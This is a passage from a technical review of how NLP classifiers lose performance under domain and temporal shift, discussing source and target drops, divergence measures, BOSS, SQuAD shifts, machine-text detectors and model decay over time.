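The worst drops are also less stable than the averages. Average scores settled after a few passes through the training data, while the lowest cross-domain score kept fluctuating. Keeping RoBERTa-base's input word embeddings fixed during fine-tuning cut its worst source drop for sentiment from 14.16 to 10.04 points but raised the average cross-domain score by only 0.5. A worst-case figure from one training run therefore needs confirming with further runs.

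Calderon and colleagues also tested large language models that received four labelled examples in the prompt and no further training. A shift here means that the examples come from a different domain than the text to classify. The comparison uses three domains per task:

| Average F1, in-domain and across domains | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 with four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5; 91.7 | 95.2; 94.7 |
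| Inference | 91.0; 89.0 | 87.0; 86.0 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4; 47.2 | 51.0; 47.9 |

GPT-4 lost less in every row, but on aspect-based sentiment it started from a much lower score. Its worst source drop for sentiment was 11.0 points, while its worst target drop was 2.0, so at least 9 of the 11 points came from a harder target. The test sets had only 200 texts per domain, which gives a score near 95 a standard error of about 1.5 points. Some of the texts may also have been in GPT-4's pretraining data. The prompted models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

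### When the share of unanswerable questions varies

The question-answering task includes questions that the accompanying document does not answer. In the main experiments, these made up 20 per cent of the questions in every domain. Calderon and colleagues then restored each domain's original share, which ranged from 5 to 40 per cent, and retrained the models.

| | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
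|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, equal shares | 0.86 | 6.29 | 5.03 |
| RoBERTa-base, varying shares | 0.71 | 15.67 | 24.42 |
| RoBERTa-large, equal shares | 0.29 | 6.01 | 2.53 |
| RoBERTa-large, varying shares | 0.47 | 13.74 | 10.55 |

The average drop barely changed, but the worst drops more than doubled. Calderon and colleagues explain that domains with more unanswerable questions are harder, so losses on harder targets offset gains on easier ones. This accounts for the source drops but not the target drops, because the target's difficulty affects both T→T and S→T. The large target drops probably occur because a model learns from its source how often to answer "no answer" and continues at a similar rate on the target, like the one-word classifier under the strong label shift. A benchmark that equalises the shares of unanswerable questions across domains, as this one does elsewhere, doesn't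 measure such losses.

### The larger drops in BOSS

The drops from source to target in BOSS are about ten times as large or more. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with about 220 million and 3 billion parameters on Amazon reviews for sentiment analysis and on MNLI for natural language inference. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with source examples in the prompt. The target scores below are averages over three datasets.

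| Task and model | Source | Targets | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, T5-base | 90.9 | 57.5 | 33.5 |
| Sentiment, T5-3B | 90.6 | 58.7 | 31.9 |
| Sentiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.8 | 72.5 | 15.2 |
| Inference, T5-base | 89.4 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| Inference, T5-3B | 90.6 | 51.9 | 38.7 |
| Inference, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.1 | 49.5 | 18.6 |

On two of the natural language inference targets, T5-base scored 36 and 37, hardly better than guessing among three labels. BOSS favours difficult targets, and without scores for models trained on those targets, we can't tell how much of each drop is due to their difficulty rather than the shift.

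Yuan and colleagues tried five methods meant to make fine-tuned models more robust, but they helped little. Only FreeLB, which perturbs the word embeddings during training, improved results on more than half of the datasets. FreeLB raised the score from 57.5 to 63.6 on AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments altered to fool classifiers, but its effect on the three target datasets for sentiment analysis ranged from −2.0 to +1.5 points.

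*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar drop, though again with T5. An ordinarily fine-tuned T5 scored 85.6 on Amazon, the source dataset, and averaged 53.1 on the BOSS sentiment targets, a drop of 32.4 points.

### Effective robustness

Another reference point comes from other models. A researcher tests many models on the same source and target, plots each model's target score against its source score, and fits a line through the points. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

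effective robustness = target score − target score predicted from the source score.

Suppose models that score 80 on the source usually score 60 on the target, and models that score 90 usually score 75. The line through these points rises by 1.5 target points for each source point. Model A scores 85 on the source and 71 on the target, and model B scores 92 and 78, so both have a source drop of 14. The line predicts target scores of 67.5 for A and 78 for B. Effective robustness is therefore 3.5 for A and 0 for B, so only A does better on the target than its source score would suggest.

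*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents such lines across many model families, architectures and training lengths. The fit improves after a logit or probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. On the logit scale, the step from 90 to 95 per cent is almost four times as large as the step from 50 to 55. Training on more source data normally moved a model along the same line without increasing its effective robustness. Pretraining on different data sometimes produced a different trend. Some shifts showed no clear line.

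Effective robustness requires labelled target texts for testing but none for training. Every model is tested on the same target, so the line already reflects the target's difficulty and any loss that the shift causes equally in all models. The measure can therefore rank models but not measure how much performance a shift takes away. If a new labelling rule lowered every model's score by 20 points, for example, the line would move down by 20 points and each model's effective robustness would stay the same.

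### Where the line fails for text

Yuan and colleagues plotted source scores against target scores and found several shapes. For sentiment and most of the toxicity targets, target scores rose linearly with source scores, but more slowly. A model that is better on both can therefore have a larger source drop. For example, if it scores 10 points higher on the source and 5 points higher on the target, its drop is 5 points larger.

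For extracting answers from a text, target scores rose slowly at first and then quickly once the source score passed a certain level. For natural language inference, the relation was mostly V-shaped, with target scores falling as source scores rose, until a turning point after which both rose together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that middling models get better at a shortcut, such as counting the words that premise and hypothesis share, and that stronger models learn to ignore it. They did not test this explanation directly.

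Models that did better on the ordinary comments in Civil Comments consistently did worse on the altered ones in AdvCivil. A line fitted to other shifts, where performance on the two datasets rose together, would have predicted the opposite.

When the relation between performance on two datasets is V-shaped, models near the turning point fall below a straight line fitted to it. They then appear unusually fragile, although they lie on the V-shaped curve. Effective robustness is therefore meaningful only after someone has checked the shape of the relation for that pair of datasets.

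In GLUE-X, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found roughly linear relations for most tasks but an inverse one for MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. They suggest that small test samples might be the cause. The two target sets contain about 404,000 and 17,000 pairs, so sampling noise would have to come mainly from the source scores.

### Measuring the target drop without much target data

The main objection to the target drop is that anyone with enough labelled target texts to train a good model would use that model and have little need to know how badly the old one transfers. Calderon and colleagues concede that T→T is often unavailable outside research and call the target drop a more theoretical measure. The source drop needs only a labelled target test set, and a few hundred texts may be enough.

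Yet many users want to know whether labelling target texts would give them a better model, and the target drop shows this. In the A to C example, a company might buy labels for C because of the source drop of 15, but a model trained on them would score 5 points lower than the one it already has. If the company only wants to know whether its model is good enough to use on C, the score of 75 matters more than either drop.

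A small pilot can give a lower bound on the target drop. If a model trained on 500 labelled target texts beats the source model, the target drop with more training data is probably at least as large as the gap in the pilot, because more data usually improves a model. If it does not beat the source model, the result is inconclusive, because 500 texts may be too few. The pilot must also set aside target texts for testing both models.

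The drop in human scores can serve as a rough substitute for the in-domain difference. In GLUE-X, the best model's average fell by 14.6 points from source to target, while the human average fell by 7.0. If the targets were also 7.0 points harder for models, the target drop would be about 7.6 points. But people and models find different texts hard. People scored about 2 points below the model on the sentiment targets and 21 points above it on the grammar exam questions. People were also given source instructions and examples, so part of their loss may come from the shift itself.

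Even when measured exactly, the target drop may understate how much new target labels would improve performance. It compares a model trained only on source data with one trained only on target data, but a user who has both would usually train on both.

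## Whether a larger divergence brings a larger loss

Every ordered pair of domains has a divergence and a drop, so a researcher with several domains can check whether the two rise together. The usual summary is a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Its square is the share of the variation in drops that a straight line accounts for, which is about half for a correlation of 0.7 and only 16 per cent for 0.4.

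### Twelve measures on three tasks

For each of three tasks, Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on each domain in turn, tested it on the others and correlated the drop in performance with twelve measures of divergence. Sentiment classification had five domains: reviews of clothing, baby products, books, cameras and films. The other two tasks label single words and had eight domains each. Part-of-speech tagging marks nouns, verbs and so on, and named-entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations. There were 20 ordered pairs of training and test domains for sentiment and 56 for each of the other tasks, or 132 in all.

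| Measure | Sentiment | Rough 95% interval for sentiment | Tagging | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence | 0.716 | 0.40 to 0.88 | 0.392 | 0.382 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.715 | 0.40 to 0.88 | 0.394 | 0.384 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.709 | 0.39 to 0.88 | 0.407 | 0.484 |
| MMD, Laplacian kernel | 0.623 | 0.25 to 0.84 | 0.389 | 0.273 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.614 | 0.24 to 0.83 | 0.248 | 0.495 |
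| Vocabulary overlap | −0.568 | −0.81 to −0.17 | −0.437 | −0.457 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.543 | 0.13 to 0.79 | 0.402 | 0.221 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.538 | 0.13 to 0.79 | 0.477 | 0.426 |
| MMD, energy kernel | 0.521 | 0.10 to 0.78 | 0.244 | 0.447 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.448 | 0.01 to 0.74 | 0.378 | 0.463 |
| CORAL | 0.267 | −0.20 to 0.63 | 0.349 | 0.484 |
| Cosine distance | −0.012 | −0.45 to 0.43 | 0.018 | 0.223 |

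The intervals use the standard Fisher approximation and treat the 20 pairs as independent. Overlap has negative correlations because it measures similarity.

The ranking of the measures changes with the task. Word-frequency divergences rank first for sentiment, the proxy A-distance for tagging, and MMD with a rational quadratic kernel for recognizing names. CORAL is second from last for sentiment but tied for second in recognizing names. The choice of kernel can matter as much as the choice of measure. MMD with a Gaussian kernel does better than with a rational quadratic one on tagging, but less than half as well on recognizing names.

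Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues cite earlier work attributing most tagging errors to words missing from the training data, which would explain why simple vocabulary overlap does well on tagging. They recommend the proxy A-distance as a reliable indicator when there is enough text to train a domain classifier, and Jensen-Shannon divergence as a strong baseline that takes little compute. They advise against cosine distance.

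### What twenty pairs can settle

The advice against cosine distance has the best support. In a rough test that treats the correlations as independent, the gap between the sentiment correlations for Rényi divergence and cosine distance is larger than chance would usually produce. The gap between Rényi divergence and CORAL narrowly fails the same test. The gap between Rényi divergence (0.716) and the proxy A-distance (0.538) could easily be due to chance, so the sentiment results don't establish a ranking among the better measures.

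Even this overstates the certainty of the result, because the pairs are not independent. Each of the five domains appears in eight of the 20 pairs, and a symmetric measure such as Jensen-Shannon divergence takes only ten different values. With ten independent pairs, the interval for Jensen-Shannon divergence would run from 0.14 to 0.93, and its lead over cosine distance would no longer pass the test.

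One domain, film reviews, also accounts for the largest losses in the sentiment results. Models trained on product or book reviews lost 13 to 19 points on film reviews, while no other pair lost more than 9. Film reviews are harder to classify even without a shift. A model trained and tested on them scored only 82.5, while models trained and tested on each of the other four domains scored 91 to 94. This in-domain difference accounts for more than half of each loss on film reviews. In the published scores, the drop correlates more strongly with whether the target is film reviews (about 0.88) than with any of the twelve measures.

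The high correlations for sentiment may therefore be due to little more than film reviews using different words and also being hard to classify. A study with two or three hard targets at different distances could separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty.

### Whether each dataset is a separate domain

These studies treat each dataset as one domain. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues tested this assumption with silhouette scores, which compare a text's average distance from the rest of its own dataset with its average distance from the nearest other dataset. A score near 1 means the datasets form tight, separate clusters, 0 means they overlap, and a negative score means texts tend to lie closer to another dataset than to their own.

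They drew 200 texts from each dataset and averaged the results of five draws. Nearly all the scores were close to zero or negative. The sentiment scores ranged from −0.20 with cosine distance to +0.02 with Jensen-Shannon divergence. The paper concludes that datasets are not distinct domains and suggests defining domains by clustering the texts instead.

This is consistent with the near-perfect domain classifiers described earlier. The silhouette score reflects how much the datasets differ relative to the variety within them. A classifier can identify a dataset from a shortcut such as a shared signature line, which barely changes the average distance between texts.

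Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also suggest that divergence predicts performance drops better where the clusters are clearer. Both the silhouette scores based on Jensen-Shannon divergence and the highest correlations rise from part-of-speech tagging to named-entity recognition to sentiment analysis, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers warn that where the clusters are unclear, other factors, such as different label shares, may explain the drops.

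### Divergence, direction and difficulty

Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own benchmark, using only Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the pairs and ignores the size of the gaps. They calculated it separately for each fine-tuned model and averaged the results:

| | Sentiment | Inference | Aspect-based sentiment |
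|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Average drop, in points | 3.45 | 2.72 | 22.99 |
| Correlation of divergence with source drop | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Correlation of divergence with target drop | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of in-domain difference with source drop | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of in-domain difference with target drop | −0.27 | 0.01 | −0.30 |

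The number of points a model loses at a given divergence varies from task to task. The inference genres have the highest average divergence but the smallest average drop, while aspect-based sentiment has a slightly lower divergence and a drop more than eight times as large.

Within inference, divergence is almost unrelated to source drop, while the in-domain difference nearly determines it. The reason is that Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, but the in-domain difference changes sign when source and target swap places. The camera and film reviews of Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues show the effect:

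| | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras to films | 17.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Films to cameras | 8.5 | 18.0 | −9.5 |

A symmetric measure gives the same value in both directions between two domains, so it cannot predict that the source drop in one direction is twice the drop in the other. Over a complete set of ordered pairs, the positive and negative in-domain differences cancel, so the in-domain difference has an ordinary correlation of exactly zero with any symmetric divergence. Jensen-Shannon divergence can therefore account for at most the 17 per cent of the variation in inference source drops that the in-domain difference leaves unexplained. This limits its ordinary correlation with source drop to about 0.41. The limit does not apply exactly to rank correlations, but the same cancellation weakens them.

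Chance also makes the correlation harder to interpret. The target drops in inference have a standard deviation of only 1.29 points, while a score near 89 measured on 2,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With 20 ordered pairs, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.43 to 0.46.

Calderon and colleagues take the stronger link between divergence and target drop as further evidence that target drop is the more reliable measure of robustness. But the link is stronger partly for arithmetic reasons. The in-domain differences cancel, so a symmetric divergence has the same covariance with both drops. Its ordinary correlation is therefore higher with the drop that varies less, which in most tasks is the target drop.

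This does not fully explain the sentiment figures of 0.43 and 0.73, because the two drops vary by similar amounts in sentiment classification. Using ranks is a likely cause, since it gives many small drops as much influence as a few large ones.

For prompted models with four examples, the correlations between divergence and source drop were 0.00, 0.02 and 0.01 on the three tasks, and those between divergence and target drop were 0.12, 0.16 and 0.19. Calderon and colleagues note that correlations tend to be stronger where average drops are larger, and that prompted models lose less because, with only a few examples, they depend less on the source domain. But these experiments used three domains per task, which gives six ordered pairs and only three different divergences. Averaging over several models does not add domains, so the results cannot rule out a moderate relation.

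### Question answering with only the passages changed

Most pairs of datasets differ in their texts and in how people collected and labelled them. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) removed most of the differences in collection and labelling. They used SQuAD, a dataset in which a system must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The task is not classification, but the design allows an unusually clean test of what explains a loss in performance.

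They built four new test sets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, with passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and answers under nearly the same instructions as for the original SQuAD. They then tested more than 100 existing models on the new sets. On the new Wikipedia questions, scores differed from the original ones by an average of only 1.5 F1 points, so repeating the procedure had little effect on scores. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the *New York Times* set, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon.

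Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. Their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the same three sets. Harder or more ambiguous questions therefore seem to explain only a small part of the models' losses, if what is hard for people is also hard for models.

They next tested whether three measurable differences between the sets could explain the drops:

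- **Answer type**, such as a number, a person or an adjective phrase.
- **Syntactic divergence**, which is how far the grammatical structure of the question differs from that of the sentence containing the answer.
- **Reasoning required**, such as combining several sentences or using knowledge of the world, which the researchers judged by hand for 192 examples per set.

For each difference, they grouped the original questions and calculated a model's score in each group. They then averaged these scores, weighting each by its group's share of the new test set. This average predicts the score the model would get if only the mix of questions had changed. Changes in answer type and syntactic divergence explained a small fraction of the drops, and changes in reasoning explained almost none.

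Questions that need world knowledge to match different wordings rose from 8.3 per cent of the original sample to 18.8 per cent of the Amazon sample. Even if a model scored 30 points lower on these questions than on others, the increase would account for only about 3 of the 17.4 points lost. Most of the loss must therefore occur within groups of questions that look comparable by these criteria.

Miller and colleagues did not test the corpus divergences discussed above, so the result does not show that those would fail too. With only three new kinds of passage, a correlation would be weak evidence anyway. They do not explain why models do so much better on newspaper articles than on Reddit posts and product reviews, and they call for measures that could.

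### Detecting machine-written text

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) compares performance losses under two kinds of shift, which are ordered by the study's design rather than by a measured divergence. Shen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Their main data source was MAGE, a collection with ten topic domains and machine texts from 27 language models.

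In the milder test, they trained on nine MAGE domains and tested on the tenth, repeating this for every domain, so only the topic changed. In the more severe test, they trained on one benchmark and tested on another, so both the topics and the language models that wrote the machine texts could change.

They report two scores. One is the AUC, which reflects how well the detector ranks machine texts above human ones. The other is the share of machine texts that the detector catches when the threshold allows it to flag only 1 per cent of human texts. For detectors trained on MAGE, the results were:

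| Tested on | What changes | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE, all domains | nothing | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE, unseen domain (average of ten) | topic | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | topic and language models | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE (mixed texts) | topic and language models | 0.787 | 24.2% |
| FAID (academic texts) | topic and language models | 0.718 | 3.8% |
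| HC3 (answers by people and ChatGPT; average of five domains) | topic and language models | 0.988 | 89.6% |

Losses are usually larger when more differs between the training and test data, but HC3 is an exception. The detector did better on HC3 than on MAGE itself, probably because HC3's early ChatGPT answers are easy to recognise. The study includes no detector trained on HC3, so its results do not separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of HC3. The same problem affects the average AUC over unseen MAGE domains, where individual domains range from 0.825 to 0.987.

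The choice of score changes the apparent size of the loss. Moving to an unseen MAGE domain lowers the AUC by about 5 per cent of its original value, but lowers the share of machine texts caught by more than a quarter. The choice of score can also change which shift looks worse. On FAID, a detector trained on MIRAGE had a higher AUC than one trained on IntelLabs (0.920 against 0.785), but at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent it caught 4.2 per cent of machine texts, while the IntelLabs detector caught 34.0 per cent.

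Both scores can understate the errors a user would see. In the unseen MAGE domains, the detectors gave 60.4 per cent of the 5,000 human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. At the usual threshold of 0.5, accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts could therefore be at most 70 per cent, even if the detectors caught every machine text. The AUC stays high because machine texts tend to score even higher, and the 1 per cent figure applies only if someone has reset the threshold using human texts from the target.

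That second figure is also less precise than the AUC. Each MAGE domain has 500 human test texts, so the threshold effectively depends on the five with the highest scores. The averages over ten domains are more reliable than any single domain's result.

As with sentiment, the loss depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. The detector trained on MAGE reached an AUC of 0.931 on IntelLabs, while the one trained on IntelLabs reached 0.533 on MAGE, barely better than chance. IntelLabs contains only peer reviews, so it covers little of the variety in MAGE. Shen and colleagues found that combining several source benchmarks improved results on a target benchmark left out of training, but a detector trained on the target itself still did far better.

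### The shape of the relation

Even when losses grow steadily with a shift, a plot against divergence may not show a straight line. In the worked example, suppose p(y|x) stays fixed and only the share of reviews containing the word changes from its source value of 0.50:

| Share of target reviews with the word | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.073 | 0.205 |
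| Change in accuracy | +0.06 | +0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

Accuracy changes by 0.03 at every step, but the divergence grows slowly at first and then faster. For small shifts, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in frequency, so halving a small shift halves the loss in accuracy but cuts the divergence to about a quarter. This curvature affects a Pearson correlation but not a rank correlation.

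The table also shows that performance can fall or rise at the same divergence. If a benchmark contained targets of both kinds, the correlation between divergence and loss could be zero even though the loss depends entirely on the shift.

The proxy A-distance can also make a steady rise in loss look like a sudden jump. A strong domain classifier puts nearly all pairs close to the maximum distance, so small and large losses appear at almost the same distance. An apparent threshold may therefore come from the measure rather than the classifier under test.

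The controlled experiments by González and colleagues provide better evidence on the shape of the relationship, though they measure error in a simple model's estimates of class shares. Under the covariate shift towards books, the error grew slowly at first and jumped at the last step, where the training set contained no book reviews. A classifier may need only a modest number of examples from a category to learn most of its vocabulary, which would explain why the error rose most at the last step.

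The sentiment data of Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues cannot show whether fine-tuned models behave the same way. All the large losses in the data come from one target, so a straight line, a curve or a threshold could fit the points. Settling the question would require many targets at intermediate distances, with the same difficulty and labelling rules.

### Why the relation is weak

A divergence includes differences that are irrelevant to the task. Telephone conversations and travel guides, two of the inference genres, use very different words, but a premise contradicts a hypothesis for much the same reasons in both. In aspect-based sentiment, the changed words are often the features the model has to find, so a similar divergence reduces performance far more.

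Concept shift has the opposite effect, causing a loss without divergence. It may also contribute to the losses in machine-text detection, because the definition of machine-written text can differ between benchmarks. FAID has a separate label for texts that people and models wrote together, and MIRAGE's training examples include human texts that a language model polished. When Shen and colleagues compare FAID's three-label detector with two-label ones, they count everything not purely human as machine text. A detector trained on another benchmark may have learned a different boundary between human and machine text.

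Target difficulty can raise or lower the source drop without any change in divergence, as in the film review example. It can also create a misleading correlation between divergence and the source drop if the hardest target happens to be the most distant. Using the target drop instead removes much of this effect.

Finally, the divergence between source and target does not account for what the model learned in pretraining. On the Amazon questions of Miller and colleagues, BiDAF, which predates BERT, lost 21.0 points, while BERT-large lost 11.9 and a version of XLNet, another pretrained model, lost 9.2. All three were tested on the same shift, so any measure of divergence between the two bodies of text would be the same, yet XLNet lost less than half as much as BiDAF. Pretraining may have made the language of product reviews familiar to the newer models before they saw any SQuAD questions, although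 they also differ from BiDAF in size and design.

More varied training data does not guarantee the same benefit. Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. On the Reddit and Amazon questions, the best of these models beat every model trained only on SQuAD, but many showed little or no improvement in robustness.

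## Performance loss over time and between user groups

Years have a natural order, unlike categories such as book and film reviews, so a researcher can train a model on one year's texts, test it on each later year, and plot its performance over time. This curve also matters in practice, because a classifier in use keeps receiving newer texts even if the platform and the task stay the same.

### Two ways to measure decay

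In the fullest design, the researcher divides a dated collection into periods, trains one model on each period and tests every model on the other periods. The resulting grid of scores allows two comparisons. Following a single model through later periods shows a change in performance that includes any change in the texts' difficulty, as the source drop does. Testing models from different periods on the same texts shows how much newer training data would improve performance, as the target drop does.

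The two measures can disagree completely, as the source and target drops did for the one-word classifier. An ageing model may lose accuracy that retraining would not restore, or it may score higher than before but still lower than a retrained model would.

Training sets from different periods need to be about the same size, because a model trained on everything up to 2018 has more examples than one trained on everything up to 2014 and might do better for that reason alone. The texts used to choose between versions of a model should also come from the training period. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, found that choosing a version using texts from the test year could exaggerate the benefit of newer training data.

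### Fast and slow decay

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on seven classification tasks and one summarisation task. They kept the training sets within each task about equal in size. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the earliest and latest periods of the classification tasks, and the two drops calculated from those scores.

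| Task and periods | Old model, old texts | New model, new texts | Old model, new texts | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet, 2015 to 2020 | 91.4 | 78.0 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 29.6 |
| Publisher of a news article, 2009–10 to 2015–16 | 94.1 | 88.2 | 52.4 | 41.7 | 35.8 |
| Type of scientific term, 1980–99 to 2010–16 | 67.9 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 10.7 | 15.3 |
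| Conference that accepted a paper, 2009–11 to 2018–20 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 72.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Type of name in a tweet, 2014 to 2019 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 68.9 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Framing of a news article, 2009–10 to 2015–16 | 27.0 | 33.4 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Stars in a Yelp review, 2013–14 to 2019 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The old model's score on framing, the aspect of an issue that an article emphasises, fell by only 1 point. Someone who watched only that score would not notice that newer training data could add more than 7 points.

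Luu and colleagues also estimate how fast performance falls. For each test period, they compare every model with the one trained on that period. They count losses as negative for models trained on earlier data and positive for models trained on later data, so that the points form one rising line, and take its slope as the rate. Averaged over test periods, the slope is 7.7 points for political party, about 5.5 for publisher, just under 1 for both names and framing, and 0.26 for Yelp. They describe the unit sometimes as a year and sometimes as a period, but the scores fit a yearly rate better. For publishers, the target drop between the earliest and latest periods averages 29.3 points over both directions. That is 4.9 points for each of the six years, which is closer to the slope of 5.5 than the 9.8 points for each of the three steps between periods.

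The party task shows how several types of shift can combine. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. This label shift alone can't explain the loss, because a classifier that identified each party's tweets as well as before would score almost the same with the shares reversed. But the old model scored 48.4, about what coin flips would score with classes in a ratio of two to one. The content that distinguishes the parties must have changed as well. One likely reason is the change of president. An attack on the president suggested a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020, so the same sentence would have a different label, as in concept shift.

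Two of the tasks use tweets from roughly the same years, yet one loses performance eight times as fast as the other, so the source of the texts does not determine how fast performance falls. Luu and colleagues measured how many of the 10,000 most frequent words each pair of periods shares. The correlation between this overlap and performance ranged from 0.14 for the Yelp task to 0.84 for the political party task. However, both overlap and performance tend to fall as the gap in time grows, so the correlation does not show that new vocabulary caused the loss.

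### Whether pretrained models deteriorate

Agarwal and Nenkova reach an apparently different conclusion, that models built on pretrained representations do not necessarily get worse with time. They chose tasks in which the correct label for a text does not depend on the date, which excludes much concept shift. The tasks were finding names in tweets (2014 to 2019), classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews (2001 to 2018), assigning *New York Times* articles to sections (1987 to 2004) and restoring capital letters in text from the same newspaper. They divided the tweets into one-year periods and the other data into three-year periods.

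The next table shows the oldest model's scores over time in three of the tasks and compares them with those of a model trained on the second-to-last period. The models without pretraining learn only from the labelled examples. All scores are versions of F1.

| Task and model | Oldest model, next period | Oldest model, last period | Newest model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, no pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
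| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| News sections, no pretraining | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |
| News sections, RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| Names in tweets, no pretraining | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| Names in tweets, RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |

The RoBERTa model trained on the oldest data lost 6.0 points on news sections as the test data got newer, but gained 4.0 on sentiment and 10.3 on names. The model trained on the newest data outperformed it on the last period in all three tasks, by 8.4 points on news sections, 5.0 on sentiment and 2.2 on names. Dividing these gaps by the number of years between the training sets gives about 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 points a year, similar to the rates Luu and colleagues found for tasks that declined more slowly.

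The gain on name recognition came almost entirely from one test year. The model trained on 2014 tweets scored between 67 and 70 on each year from 2015 to 2018, then 77.8 on 2019. Every model tested on both 2018 and 2019 scored about 10 points higher on 2019, so the 2019 tweets were probably easier. Luu and colleagues used the same collection of tweets for a simpler task, classifying names already marked in the text, and found that a model's score fell as it aged. Both studies found that newer training data helped.

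Much of the disagreement is therefore about which comparison counts as decay. Luu and colleagues keep the test period fixed so that changes in the difficulty of the test data cannot affect the result. Agarwal and Nenkova object that a fixed test period can show the benefit of retraining but not whether a model in use is getting worse. Both points are correct. A company needs to track its classifier's own score to know whether it is still good enough, and to compare it with a newer model when deciding whether to pay for new labels.

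Some of the 4-point rise in sentiment scores could also be due to negative reviews becoming more common, because the scores are F1 for negative reviews, which changes with the class balance.

Pretraining seems to slow decay. Without it, the oldest model lost 11.7 points on news sections, about twice as much as RoBERTa, although the two models also differ in design. But RoBERTa's pretraining text extends to 2019, so it may already have contained the language of every "future" test period. Agarwal and Nenkova give two reasons to doubt that this overlap explains their results. Models using GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, did not deteriorate on average on Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018, and RoBERTa deteriorated on news sections despite the overlap. Performance can therefore stay stable without overlap, and overlap doesn't guarantee stability. Measuring how much overlap helps would require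 pretraining the same model on text from different periods.

### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled a benchmark of gradual shifts over time, with two text datasets. One assigns headlines from the news site HuffPost to 11 categories and covers 2012 to 2018. The other assigns titles from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, to 172 subject categories and covers 2007 to 2022. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT on the earlier years. To check whether the later texts were simply harder, they also trained a model on a mixture of all years. Accuracies are in per cent:

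| | Trained and tested on earlier years | Trained on earlier years, tested on later | Trained on all years, tested on later |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| arXiv | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

Mixed training recovers 7.7 of the 9.0 points lost on HuffPost and 6.2 of the 7.8 lost on arXiv. Harder texts would therefore explain less than 2 points of each loss. This holds only if the mixed training set contains none of the test texts, since any overlap would raise the scores in the last column.

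Concept shift may cause some of the loss on arXiv. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that was once popular in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. A title containing it may therefore belong to a different category than before. The proportion of texts in each category also changes over time in both datasets.

The losses are larger than a typical collection of dated texts would show, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets with a substantial drop in performance. They then tried cut-off dates that put between 40 and 80 per cent of the data in the earlier part, and kept the date with the largest difference. BOSS has a similar bias. By contrast, Chang and colleagues found an average loss of only 0.20 points between years of Amazon reviews.

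On HuffPost, much of the loss appears as soon as the training period ends. Accuracy was 79.4 per cent in the training period. In the worst later year, it was only 1.7 points below the average for all the later years, so even the best later year must have been several points below the training period. A straight line fitted to the later years would miss this initial fall.

### Old language or old labels

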